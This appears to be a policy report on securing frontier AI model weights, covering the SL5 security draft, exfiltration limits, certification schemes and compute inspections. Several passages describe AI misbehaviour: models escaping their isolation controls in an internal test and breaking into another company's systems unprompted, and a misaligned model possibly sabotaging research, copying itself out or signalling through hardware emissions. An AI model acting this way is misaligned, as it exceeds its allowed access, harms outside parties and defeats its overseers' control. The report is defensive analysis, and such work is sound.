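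RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by their resources, and the experts judged how feasible each method was for each class. Eight of the 38 were probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but feasible for states, so a company that prepares only for criminals could leave all eight open. Each class has a matching security level:

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it requires | Independent layers of security |
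|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Restricted software for handling weights, SP 800-171 | 2 |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on output, FedRAMP High | 4 |
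| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top secret intelligence | 8 |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The table also shows roughly where other schemes stand. SP 800-171, the standard behind CMMC Level 2, is one of dozens of measures at SL3. FedRAMP High, which BIS used as the basis for its conditions for data centers abroad, is one of dozens at SL4. A site with only FedRAMP High could still lack, for example, hardware limits on how fast data leaves the weight storage or any vetting of its investors.

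The number of independent layers doubles at each step from SL3 to SL5. If each layer had a 50% chance of stopping an attack, the chance that the attack got through would be:

- 2 layers: 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%
- 4 layers: 0.5⁴ ≈ 6%
- 8 layers: 0.5⁸ ≈ 0.4%

The 50% figure is invented, and the calculation works only if the layers fail independently. A trusted employee who helped the attacker might defeat several layers at once.

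RAND said in 2024 that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. It also warned that its lists of measures were not a complete standard, so someone else would have to write one.

### The task force and its assumed attacker

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project founded in March 2025, published its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a year later. About 100 people work on the technical side of the project, including security engineers from AI laboratories. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also mentions data center operators and chip providers as participants. The draft thanks OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, but notes that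 they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft as an overlay on SP 800-53, the approach that the Foundation for American Innovation recommended to NIST. Security teams already know the catalog, companies that use it can adopt the additions more easily, and the format makes it obvious what is new. For example, one SP 800-53 control requires two people to approve certain commands but leaves the list of commands blank. Under the overlay, companies should concentrate on operations that involve their most important models or the keys protecting them.

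The assumed attacker is equivalent to 1,000 experts who are years ahead of public knowledge and who work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. If they worked for four years, the budget would come to:

$1,000,000,000 ÷ (1,000 experts × 4 years) = $250,000 per expert per year

That might cover little more than salaries and equipment, but the attacker can also use infrastructure and secret access that a state has built up over decades. RAND also points out that a state can reuse an expensive hacking tool in many operations, so each additional attack costs it much less than the tool did.

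The draft is intended mainly for a laboratory that is close to fully automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a laboratory to get more value from using its best models internally than from selling access to them, which makes it easier to accept a network with no connection to customers. They want laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

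The company decides which of its models are "covered", meaning capable enough to need SL5 protection. If it sets the threshold too high, it could follow the draft and still leave a dangerous model uncovered.

### An isolated network with weight enclaves

The SL5 network has no connection to any outside network. It contains weight enclaves, which hold the machines that need direct access to the weights, including those that train, run or fine-tune a covered model. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in the enclaves, and researchers may not write and run code interactively there.

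Research would be very slow if every experiment had to meet that standard, so the draft lets less thoroughly reviewed code run on confined machines elsewhere on the SL5 network. If the model at the example site proposed an experiment on a smaller model, the experiment would run outside the enclave, where malicious code could not read the 2-terabyte file directly.

Each enclave must be in a single building. Enclaves may not connect directly to each other by network, so large transfers between them have to travel on encrypted drives. The rest of the SL5 network can link several sites, but each link needs at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, in case one has a flaw.

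This design cannot serve the public. The example site's customer portal would have to stay outside the SL5 network, and the portal's copy of the weights would be easier to steal than the copy inside. SL5 is therefore most useful for models that a company has not yet released or never will. RAND also concluded that protecting models in public use at this level would need more research.

### How long a theft would take

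The draft limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so that an intruder who has defeated every other defense still needs a long time to get the weights out. The 2-terabyte file contains 16 trillion bits. At two illustrative speeds, the transfer would take:

16,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 10,000,000,000 bits per second = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes

16,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000 bits per second = 16,000,000 seconds, or about 185 days

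Neither speed comes from the draft, which says companies should set the limit according to the size of the model and the attacker they expect, "to make weight exfiltration infeasible within acceptable time scales". (Exfiltration means getting data out without permission.) Hardware has to enforce the limit, so that an intruder cannot raise it by taking over the software. The draft leaves the acceptable time as an open question, whereas BIS chose six months in its diffusion rule, which means a limit of about one megabit per second for this file.

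Six months seems short against an attacker who is prepared to work for years, especially since the limit is supposed to hold even if nobody notices the theft. To stretch the transfer to two years, the limit would have to be:

16,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 63,072,000 seconds ≈ 254,000 bits per second

But a thief who used the entire connection would crowd out the researchers' traffic, and somebody would probably investigate. A thief who used only a tenth of a one-megabit connection would need about five years, and by then the model might be worth little.

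The method works less well for small models. A model with 20 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take less than two days to exfiltrate at one megabit per second. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the limit depends on the model being much larger than the outputs researchers need, and call for other controls when it is not.

A limit of one megabit per second allows about 20,000 English words per second, at six bytes per word. That is plenty for human readers, but if 10,000 AI agents shared the connection, each could send only two words per second. The draft suggests removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, or moving the systems with the highest data needs into the enclave. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought they would be ineffective and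 severely hamper legitimate work.

### Chips, rooms, staff and suppliers

AI chips in an enclave must protect the weights even from the server they are plugged into. Each chip has to control who can read its memory, encrypt what it sends to other chips, resist physical tampering and run only signed code. Existing products do not do all of this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor for part of their memory protection, and chip makers' security claims generally exclude physical attacks. An attacker might also leak the weights by combining several operations that are each permitted. Designers have to add these protections before a chip goes into production, so laboratories need to start negotiating with chip makers years in advance.

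The rooms follow a suitable subset of ICD 705, the intelligence agencies' rules for secure rooms, with interlocking doors that let people through one at a time. Racks that process covered models need metal shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, over a wide range of frequencies. In terms of power, this is a reduction by a factor of:

10^(100 ÷ 10) = 10,000,000,000

The shielding is partly a precaution against the model, since Thiergart and colleagues think an advanced AI might be able to send messages by varying its hardware's emissions.

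The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels. People at the lowest level have ordinary company access, sign a nondisclosure agreement and undergo screening every 18 months. From the third level up, employees must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Custodians of the weights are at the fifth level. The company rescreens them every 13 months, monitors them intensively and restricts what they do after they leave. Only custodians may enter the secure area without an escort, and two authorized people must always be present. If hardware fails daily, the company could have to employ many custodians just to escort technicians.

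For hardware, the company keeps an inventory of suppliers, tests for counterfeits, inspects critical parts, for instance with X-rays, and extends its security requirements to subcontractors. It must also treat outside data as a possible means of attack. The company holds new training data in a separate area while software scans it for poisoned examples and other malicious content, and people review what the software flags.

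### Why it is not yet a certification

Nobody can hold a meaningful SL5 certificate yet. The March draft is version 0.1 and covers only part of what a site would need. A complete version would build on Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's level for secret information in the cloud, but the draft does not yet map the two against each other. It also leaves many values for the company to set.

The draft has no outside assessor. The company's chief security officer or the site's security manager accredits the room, whereas under ICD 705 a government official does. In ISO/IEC's terms this is a first-party declaration. Even an honest and skilled security officer works for the company that would bear the cost of any delay. Thiergart and colleagues ask in an appendix whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance. It would at least make a company write down what it has done, and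 if a government or an industry group later created an outside body, that body could check the record.

Two sites could also both claim SL5 but have different protection, because the subset of ICD 705 that applies depends on whether the company is mainly worried about theft of weights and keys, or also about sabotage and theft of research. A certificate would have to state which of these concerns determined the site's requirements.

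Three of the problems that the draft leaves open could change the design:

- **Staff vetting.** Private companies cannot search government intelligence files, so they may miss a well-prepared spy. The draft substitutes a disclosure form modeled on the one for US security clearances, but asks whether companies will need government help. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may also restrict how closely they can monitor employees.
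- **Poisoned data.** The draft concedes that the best available detection methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. It requires companies to isolate incoming data and invest in research, but the necessary breakthroughs may not come.
- **Links between sites.** Even several encryption devices in a row may not secure a long-distance connection against a state. If drives have to carry all large transfers, training one model across several cities could become impractical.

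The example site illustrates the last problem. At one megabit per second, sending a full 14-terabyte checkpoint to another building would take about three and a half years. A courier could deliver it in a day, but sites that train together normally exchange updates far more than once a day.

### The four strategic risks

Thiergart and colleagues give a geopolitical reason for protecting these models. They argue that AI that can automate research could improve very quickly, and that states have strong incentives to acquire it or to stop their rivals from having it.

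SL5 is strongest on theft, and addresses sabotage through its rules on signed code, suppliers and incoming data. Like the published export rules, it barely covers drone or missile attacks.

The draft does little to address the risk of foreign control. The overlay includes the SP 800-53 control on supplier assessments, which covers foreign ownership of suppliers. But the draft doesn't limit who may own the laboratory or which country the site may be in. RAND went somewhat further by including investor vetting in SL4. It also warned that companies would find it significantly harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic targets.

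The draft does not cover use risk, because it takes the operator's purposes as given. Strong isolation could make a hostile use of the model easier to hide, because few people would know about it and those who did would face restrictions after leaving. The two-person rule offers modest protection, because an executive who wanted to take a copy of the model for personal use would need help from at least one custodian, who might refuse.

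The draft also postpones measures aimed at misaligned AI, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Such a model might sabotage research or try to copy itself out of the building. Many defenses against spies would also help against a misaligned model, including the limit on outgoing data. But an air gap keeps outside attackers out, and a misaligned model would already be inside, with legitimate access to research systems. The omission becomes more serious as models get better at hacking.

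### Research ideas are harder to protect than weights

A rival can gain a lot without taking any weights, by taking the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to cover this knowledge. It identifies 44 attack vectors and proposes five insight security levels, again matched to five classes of attacker.

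Limits on outgoing data are almost useless here. A page of notes with 3,000 characters contains about 24,000 bits, so at one megabit per second it would leave in:

24,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.024 seconds

An employee could also just remember it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a rival can learn some insights from a short conversation or a glance at a screen.

The main proposed remedy is compartmentalization, or dividing knowledge so that few people know the whole of an important method. At the example site, one team might know how to prepare the training data and another how to adjust the learning process, so a spy in either team would learn only half of the method. The two lowest of the five levels mostly extend ordinary company security, and the third adds formal classification of ideas. The top two could require isolated buildings and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication,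 and some of their measures might need government support and years of preparation.

This is a serious drawback for a research organization, because researchers often make progress by hearing about each other's work. Under the framework, each company decides which insights are worth protecting.

Stolen weights are useful to almost anyone who can afford the chips to run the model. Stolen insights are more useful to a state or company that already has enough chips and data to train its own, and they may stay useful after any one model is out of date. SL5 counts research and software among the assets it protects, but several of its most distinctive measures, such as the outgoing data limit and the enclaves, mainly protect large files like weights.

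### Whether a strong attacker still needs a state

RAND's classes assume that skill, money and infrastructure tend to go together, with states at the top. AI is making the skill much cheaper.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The attack required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take humans 20 hours, and the model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then built a much harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger defenses and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on December 1 that both OpenAI models had broken into it in every completed run.

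Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing to get in. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

These results don't show that $168 is enough to steal from an AI data center, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports tests on real software and hardware, with a success rate of 39% on hard challenges and no success on the most difficult group, which Irregular calls Elite. Real attackers also seem to be doing less than the best models can. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*,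 reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new.

Criminals may soon have better hacking tools. In 2025 the best publicly downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones in hacking ability, and AISI later found that the gap had narrowed. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, so if the gap were ten months, a downloadable equivalent would arrive around September 2027. AISI cautions that its comparison may not predict whether downloadable models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

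A state still has advantages that an AI model cannot give a criminal group, such as the ability to place a spy in a company for years, intercept a shipment of chips or threaten an employee's family abroad. But models may soon help criminal groups carry out digital attacks that RAND's experts thought in 2024 only states could manage. RAND expected its feasibility scores to change. A company that chose SL3 because it was worried only about criminals should probably now consider parts of SL4.

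The hacking ability of AI models also strengthens the case for isolating the weights, because a model needs some connection to its target. But a laboratory that runs a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra on its SL5 network has put a model highly skilled at hacking inside the air gap. Future versions of the draft will almost certainly need to cover misaligned AI before long. Defenders could also use these models to find and fix flaws before an attacker does.

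### Cost, slower research and doubts that it can work

AI companies might reasonably object that SL5 would cost too much and that signed code, escorts and isolated networks would slow them down, so a competitor without these measures could get ahead. RAND's experts disagreed most about these measures. Some insisted that the number of people with access to the weights must fall to the low tens, and others considered this unnecessary or unworkable.

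The draft reduces the burden by applying the strictest rules only to enclaves and covered models. It also separates preparing for SL5 from activating it, so a company can construct a suitable building now and postpone the most disruptive rules until a model justifies them. The company must still pay for the shielding and special chips early, even though it may never need them.

National interest does not settle the matter either, since slower research could also cost a country its lead. Suppose a laboratory is 12 months ahead of a foreign rival, and SL5 would slow its research by 10% for two years:

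24 months × 10% = 2.4 months of the lead lost to security

If a theft would wipe out the whole lead, SL5 is worthwhile on this measure when it reduces the chance of theft by more than:

2.4 ÷ 12 = 20 percentage points

A laboratory that is already well protected might not gain much, but one that a capable state could easily steal from probably would. The case is stronger if the stolen model could cause harm beyond the loss of the laboratory's lead.

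Some experts doubt that SL5 could work, however much is spent on it. A few told RAND that no system could significantly hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state, while some thought SL3 was enough to protect against any attacker. The pessimists can point to breaches at US intelligence agencies, which had far more experience keeping secrets than any AI company. The public record cannot settle the question, because states hide their successes and defenders rarely publicize the attacks they stop.

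RAND and the task force make a weaker claim for SL5 than the one skeptics reject. RAND describes SL1 to SL4 as likely to stop the attackers they are designed for, but requires only that SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. A state can mount only a limited number of those. If stealing a model from the example site took 1,000 experts and several years, the state would have to give up other operations and would risk discovery throughout. It might still succeed, but the victim might have replaced the model by then.

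## Proposals to certify AI developers or inspect what a data center is used for

The Security Level 5 draft does not provide for an outside assessor or for any check on the operator's purposes. Other proposals would fill one of these two gaps, either by having a government agency or an industry body certify AI developers or by letting inspectors check what the chips in a data center are doing. Little of this exists yet, so the evidence comes mainly from other industries and from technical designs.

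### Who would certify AI developers

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, RAND, 2025) examines how the United States gets companies in other industries to protect dangerous or sensitive things. It covers chemical plants, nuclear reactors, the electric grid, health records, payment cards and government contractors. It concludes that a working security regime needs four elements: an organization with enough authority and staff, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties or rewards that make compliance worthwhile.

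Regimes that lacked one of these elements tended to work poorly. An industry group ran voluntary standards for the electric grid for years, but some companies did not fully follow the standards until Congress gave the group power to penalize violators in 2005. Health regulators had legal authority but too few staff. Their investigative staff fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023 while complaints and data breaches rose. The government did not update its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants for more than a decade, and its authority to enforce the rules expired in 2023.

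The findings on verification are the most relevant to AI, because AI developers now mostly vouch for themselves. The health department at first relied mainly on companies' own assessments, and when it began auditing a sample, it found widespread noncompliance. In 2019, the Defense Department similarly found that some contractors who had attested to their own security lacked basics such as multifactor login. Mitch and colleagues describe the outside assessments in CMMC as the department's attempt to correct this problem. With that requirement suspended, the department again relies mostly on contractors' attestations.

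The study is better evidence about compliance than about security. Companies publish little about how well their defenses work, so the researchers could not establish which regime keeps attackers out best.

They sketched three possible regimes for AI developers, plus a fourth option that relies on self-regulation. Their ratings are below, with the last column reversed so that "high" means a heavy burden:

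| Option | How it would work | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal standards | Congress makes security compulsory for developers of high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | An extension of FedRAMP approves developers whose models agencies use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certificate | A consortium sets standards and certifies its members | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
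| Self-regulation | Companies choose their own practices, with some government help | Low | Low | Low |

Under the legal option, a developer's duties would depend on how much computation it used to train its models. In the study's example, the strictest tier starts at 10^26 operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, in the training data. If the example site's model learned from 20 trillion tokens, its training took:

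6 × 1 trillion parameters × 20 trillion tokens = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

The tenant would therefore be in the top tier despite having no government customer. It would have to submit a security plan, report serious security incidents within 72 hours, admit inspectors and let government hackers test its defenses.

The fines might not be enough to change its behavior. The example penalty for a critical violation starts at $10 million and could grow by $5 million a day. After 30 days it would be:

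$10 million + (30 × $5 million) = $160 million

But the study also suggests capping total fines at, for example, 2% of annual revenue. A developer with revenue of $5 billion would then pay at most $100 million, which it might accept if it would lose its lead over a competitor by stopping to fix the problem. The regulator's power to suspend training would probably deter it more.

Authorization for federal use would extend FedRAMP's checks from the cloud service to the developer. But a developer could avoid the new rules by not selling to agencies, and the government would hesitate to set rules that led the developers of the best models to stop selling to it.

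An industry consortium would know the technology well and could update its standards quickly. But it would have to publicize its own members' failures, and companies that expected to look bad could decline to join.

All these options mostly protect developers from outsiders. The legal option is meant to prevent misuse as well as theft, but the study's sample requirement for the top tier is to stop foreign states from accessing, copying or tampering with the weights. A tenant that used its own model to spy on a competitor could still meet that requirement.

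### Calls for a larger government role

In August 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called on the US government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, a status that 16 sectors already have. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports that ARI wants the designation to cover models, weights, chips and data centers. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would lead on cyberthreats.

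Designation would give AI companies access to federal help, often for free, including incident response and threat intelligence. These services are useful, but designation would not require a site to pass an inspection. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told Johnson that he expects the government to designate frontier models eventually. He also noted that the space and cloud industries have asked for the same status, and predicted that agencies would fight over which of them leads on AI security.

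Others argue that the government should take responsibility for laboratory security. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) calls laboratory security a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. A 2025 War on the Rocks article compares laboratories working toward advanced AI to private nuclear facilities and argues that disclosure rules fall far short of what such places need. IAPS's *After Mythos* more modestly proposes that the NSA offer voluntary help detecting threats to data centers that hold frontier model weights.

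The case for government help is strongest for tasks such as staff vetting, where only a state has the necessary information, and weaker for spending public money on locks and alarms for companies that can easily afford them.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a system closer to certification. Government agencies would define hazard levels for AI, as the Energy Department does for nuclear facilities, and independent examiners would work inside the companies. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. A developer that used its model to gain political influence would not obviously fall under any of them.

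The Trump administration may already have gone further than these proposals. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a de facto federal licensing system for AI models. The administration had not published the framework by mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Such a system might prevent harm, but a buyer or a foreign government cannot rely on an approval without knowing what the test was.

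### What an inspector would see

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out steps toward checking what AI chips are used for, whereas an ordinary security audit checks who can access them. Developers would notify the government before large training runs, and might later need approval for them. The largest data centers would send usage reports to an auditor, and inspectors would check the reports against what they found on site.

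The usage reports could reveal only whether a chip is in use, not what it is running. In one version, the auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to a randomly chosen chip. If the chip fails to answer in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe more intrusive methods, meant for governments that distrust each other. Combined with two other designs, an inspection of the example site could go like this:

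1. Inspectors visit during construction to confirm that the building has no hidden rooms for undeclared chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks nuclear sites in a similar way, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) applies the practice to data centers.
2. They count the chips and install cameras, so that nobody can remove chips unnoticed.
3. A device at the edge of the cluster records a digital fingerprint and a time for all data that enters or leaves, as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes.
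4. The tenant declares its computing jobs, including how many chips each used and for how long.
5. Inspectors choose some of the jobs and re-run parts of them in a separate data center that both sides trust. If the results match, the declarations were probably true.
6. They add up the computing time they cannot account for and judge whether it would be enough for a forbidden training run.

Suppose the site has 10,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Over 90 days they provide:

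10,000 chips × 24 hours × 90 days = 21,600,000 chip-hours

If inspectors can account for 20,000,000 chip-hours, 1,600,000 remain. At 40% of its top speed for 16-bit arithmetic, a chip could perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations in that time. That is about 2% of 10^26, so the tenant cannot have secretly trained a second model with that much computation.

The same 1,600,000 chip-hours would be plenty for using a finished model. Running the trillion-parameter model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, or 2 × 10^12. Even if the chips ran at only a tenth of their training speed, they could produce:

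2.3 × 10^23 ÷ (2 × 10^12) ≈ 115 billion tokens

With that much output, the tenant could search a great deal of software for flaws or write millions of tailored political messages. An inspection designed to rule out secret training could miss these uses, which matter just as much.

Re-running jobs also has limits. Suppose the tenant declares 1,000 jobs, of which 10 are false, and inspectors can always spot a false job if they re-run it. If they choose one job in ten at random, the chance that they miss all 10 is about:

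0.9^10 ≈ 35%

If they choose only one job in a hundred, the chance is about 90%. Checking more jobs is expensive, because re-running a tenth of the site's work as fast as the site produces it takes about a tenth as many chips as the site uses. Both sides must also trust that the second data center will not leak the tenant's secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

### What the tenant could hide

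A developer could divide a forbidden training run among several small sites that each look harmless. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with around 5,000 chips might together carry out a large run, so inspectors may have to monitor many more buildings than the obvious ones. The developer could also disguise training as ordinary use of a model. Power consumption might reveal this, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that monitoring it would work reliably against a state trying to cheat. Better algorithms make detection harder by reducing the computing a dangerous model needs.

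One remedy is to limit the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast links with each other and only a slow link to the outside. The group could still run a finished model to answer questions, but it could not efficiently join a large training run. This is promising for controlling training, but it deliberately leaves people free to use finished models.

Most of the methods need years of research before anyone could use them. Physical inspections could begin much sooner if governments allowed access. Whistleblowers and interviews would also work early, and they may reveal why the company ran a job, which no device can do.

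The purpose of a workload is the hardest thing to inspect. The fingerprinting design explicitly does not address which workloads a government should allow. A tenant could truthfully declare a job as "testing the model's ability to find software flaws" whether it planned to fix the flaws or use them against a foreign ministry. An attack over the internet might show up in the record of outgoing data, but a search for flaws in a copy of the ministry's software would not.

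Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Such verification is plausible for the number of chips and the size of a training run, but much less so for the operator's intentions.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organization that would certify whole jurisdictions. It would work with national regulators on standards for data centers and AI companies, then check whether each country had written them into law and could enforce them. Participating countries would refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and might also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

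Aviation already works somewhat like this. If a country's aviation regulator falls short of international standards, the United States can bar that country's airlines, even careful ones. This gives airlines a reason to want a competent regulator at home.

Under the proposal, national regulators would deal with companies directly, so foreign inspectors would normally stay out of the laboratories. Trager and colleagues chose this partly to protect secrets, because states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn about nuclear technology. The disadvantage is that other countries would have to trust the national regulator. If the example site were in the United States, the Chinese government would learn that US regulation had been certified, but it would learn nothing about the site.

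The proposal excludes AI built under a state's direct authority for military, intelligence or similar purposes. Trager and colleagues expect military arms control to be slower and more difficult, so the exclusion makes an agreement more likely. But it leaves out many of the uses that could most directly change the balance of power between states.

Who runs the organization would matter too. Private standards bodies can usually act faster than intergovernmental ones but have less legitimacy. Powerful countries may refuse to join an intergovernmental body unless they get extra influence, which may make weaker countries distrust it. The IAEA reserves board seats for the ten countries that its outgoing board judges most advanced in nuclear technology. A similar rule for AI would give the most influence to the governments whose companies most need oversight.

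### Where the nuclear comparison works and fails

US nuclear licensing comes closer than any commercial certificate to a test of strategic risk. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may not license a commercial reactor if it believes the license would be "inimical to the common defense and security" or to public health and safety. The act also bars companies under foreign control from holding such a license, with exceptions since 2024 for some friendly countries. A company must have a license to run a reactor, whereas it can choose not to seek FedRAMP authorization.

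Even this regime does not cover all strategic risk. The commission's rules do not require owners to design reactors to withstand attacks by an enemy of the United States, and they leave defense against a foreign military to the government.

The IAEA deals with a different danger, that a country might secretly divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors keep accounts, much as an auditor does for money. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships out 30:

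100 + 20 − 30 = 90 kilograms

If inspectors measure only 82 kilograms, 8 are missing. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms as its threshold because it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb from that amount.

Accounting of this kind does not work for model weights. If the example site has 11 copies of the weights and a thief makes another, inspectors will still count 11. They could not learn much from examining the files either. Measurements can show whether uranium is suitable for a bomb, but the same weights may be able to both summarize crop reports and find flaws in encryption.

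Chips are a better match for controlled nuclear items because they are physical objects and few companies can make them. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each controlled nuclear item has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Inspectors could plausibly track most of the advanced chips, but inspecting a chip may not reveal whether it helped train a forbidden model last month. Belfield also accepts that the comparison would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made huge facilities unnecessary.

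### State laws on frontier developers

Three US states have laws that apply to private AI developers even if they have no government contract. The laws do not regulate data centers as such, so at the example site they could cover the tenant but not the company that runs the building.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to addressing what a data center is used for. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and how they protect unreleased model weights. They must also assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally and regularly send the state a summary. The law also protects employees who report certain dangers.

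The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow, however. It requires a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. If the tenant's executives closely directed a model as it broke into a competitor's network, the attack could fall outside that part of the definition. The law also excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government.

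New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will also require large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

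These laws could expose some dangerous uses, especially if an employee comes forward, but they mainly cover disasters. A company that quietly gained leverage over a government, without killing anyone or losing control of its model, would probably not have to report it.

### Models that stay inside the laboratory

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, including debates about whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back.

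SOC 2 reports, like FedRAMP certificates, would normally miss such models because the models have no customers. Belfield's last proposed step, a review of safety tests before release, would never happen for them either. A strict release review could encourage a company to keep a model internal, where it could still do valuable research.

Internal models can also harm outsiders. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an internal test of hacking ability in which the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, without being told to target it.

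Rules based on training avoid this problem because they apply to a large training run whether or not the company releases the model. Notice of training runs and RAND's legal option would therefore both cover internal models, but they could miss a smaller model that later improvements had made unexpectedly dangerous.

### The case that use is the largest gap

Unlike a thief or saboteur, an operator doesn't have to get past anyone's defenses to misuse its own model. If the example site's tenant is the only company with a model that can break a common form of encryption, strong security against theft also protects its monopoly on that capability.

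The market is unlikely to correct this. Customers demand protection for their own data and can switch providers if they do not get it, but the people whose communications the tenant might read are not its customers and may never find out.

Public law also leaves much of this gap open. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that AI laws often exempt defense and national security. The EU's AI Act is the clearest example. Separate rules may apply, but governments often do not publish them, so outsiders cannot tell whether they exist.

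Without routine oversight, a government may notice a dangerous use late and respond crudely. In June 2026 the US government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days, as Rasser (2026) notes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Regular inspections might have given officials milder options, such as restricting one function or one group of users.

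In its diffusion rule, BIS attached conditions on use to its approval of data centers abroad. If a government can forbid a site in Abu Dhabi from helping with repression, it could in principle impose the same condition on a site in Virginia.

### The case against having auditors judge power

A security assessor can check whether two people approved the export of a file, but no comparable test exists for whether a model gives its owner too much power. Suppose the tenant offers the US government a model that finds software flaws. One competent assessor might conclude that the deal helps protect the country, and another that it could provoke an arms race. More evidence might not settle the disagreement.

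The difficulty is as great within a country. A model that helps a small party write better campaign material changes the balance of power, and many voters would welcome that. An unelected assessor who refused a certificate for that reason would be making a political decision. A government could also abuse the system by withholding certificates from companies that helped its opponents.

A national certificate would not convince foreign governments, which most need the reassurance. Chinese officials would have little reason to accept an American firm's finding that an American data center posed no threat to China, and Americans would be just as skeptical of a Chinese firm's finding about a Chinese one. Governments normally settle such matters by negotiation, in which each side can demand something in return.

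Inspecting use also creates risks. An examiner who could read every prompt at the example site would know the tenant's research plans and its customers' secrets, which would make the examiner a valuable target for spies. A certificate might also reassure the public about something that nobody had really established.

On this view, legislatures should decide which uses to forbid, courts should judge violations, voters should be able to remove officials who misuse AI, and diplomats should handle disputes between states. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* likewise favors correction "through representative government", though it adds that governments need visibility into how AI affects national security. OpenAI has an interest in who oversees it, but it is right about visibility, because legislators have to know a model exists before they can regulate it, and courts need a record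 of how it was used.

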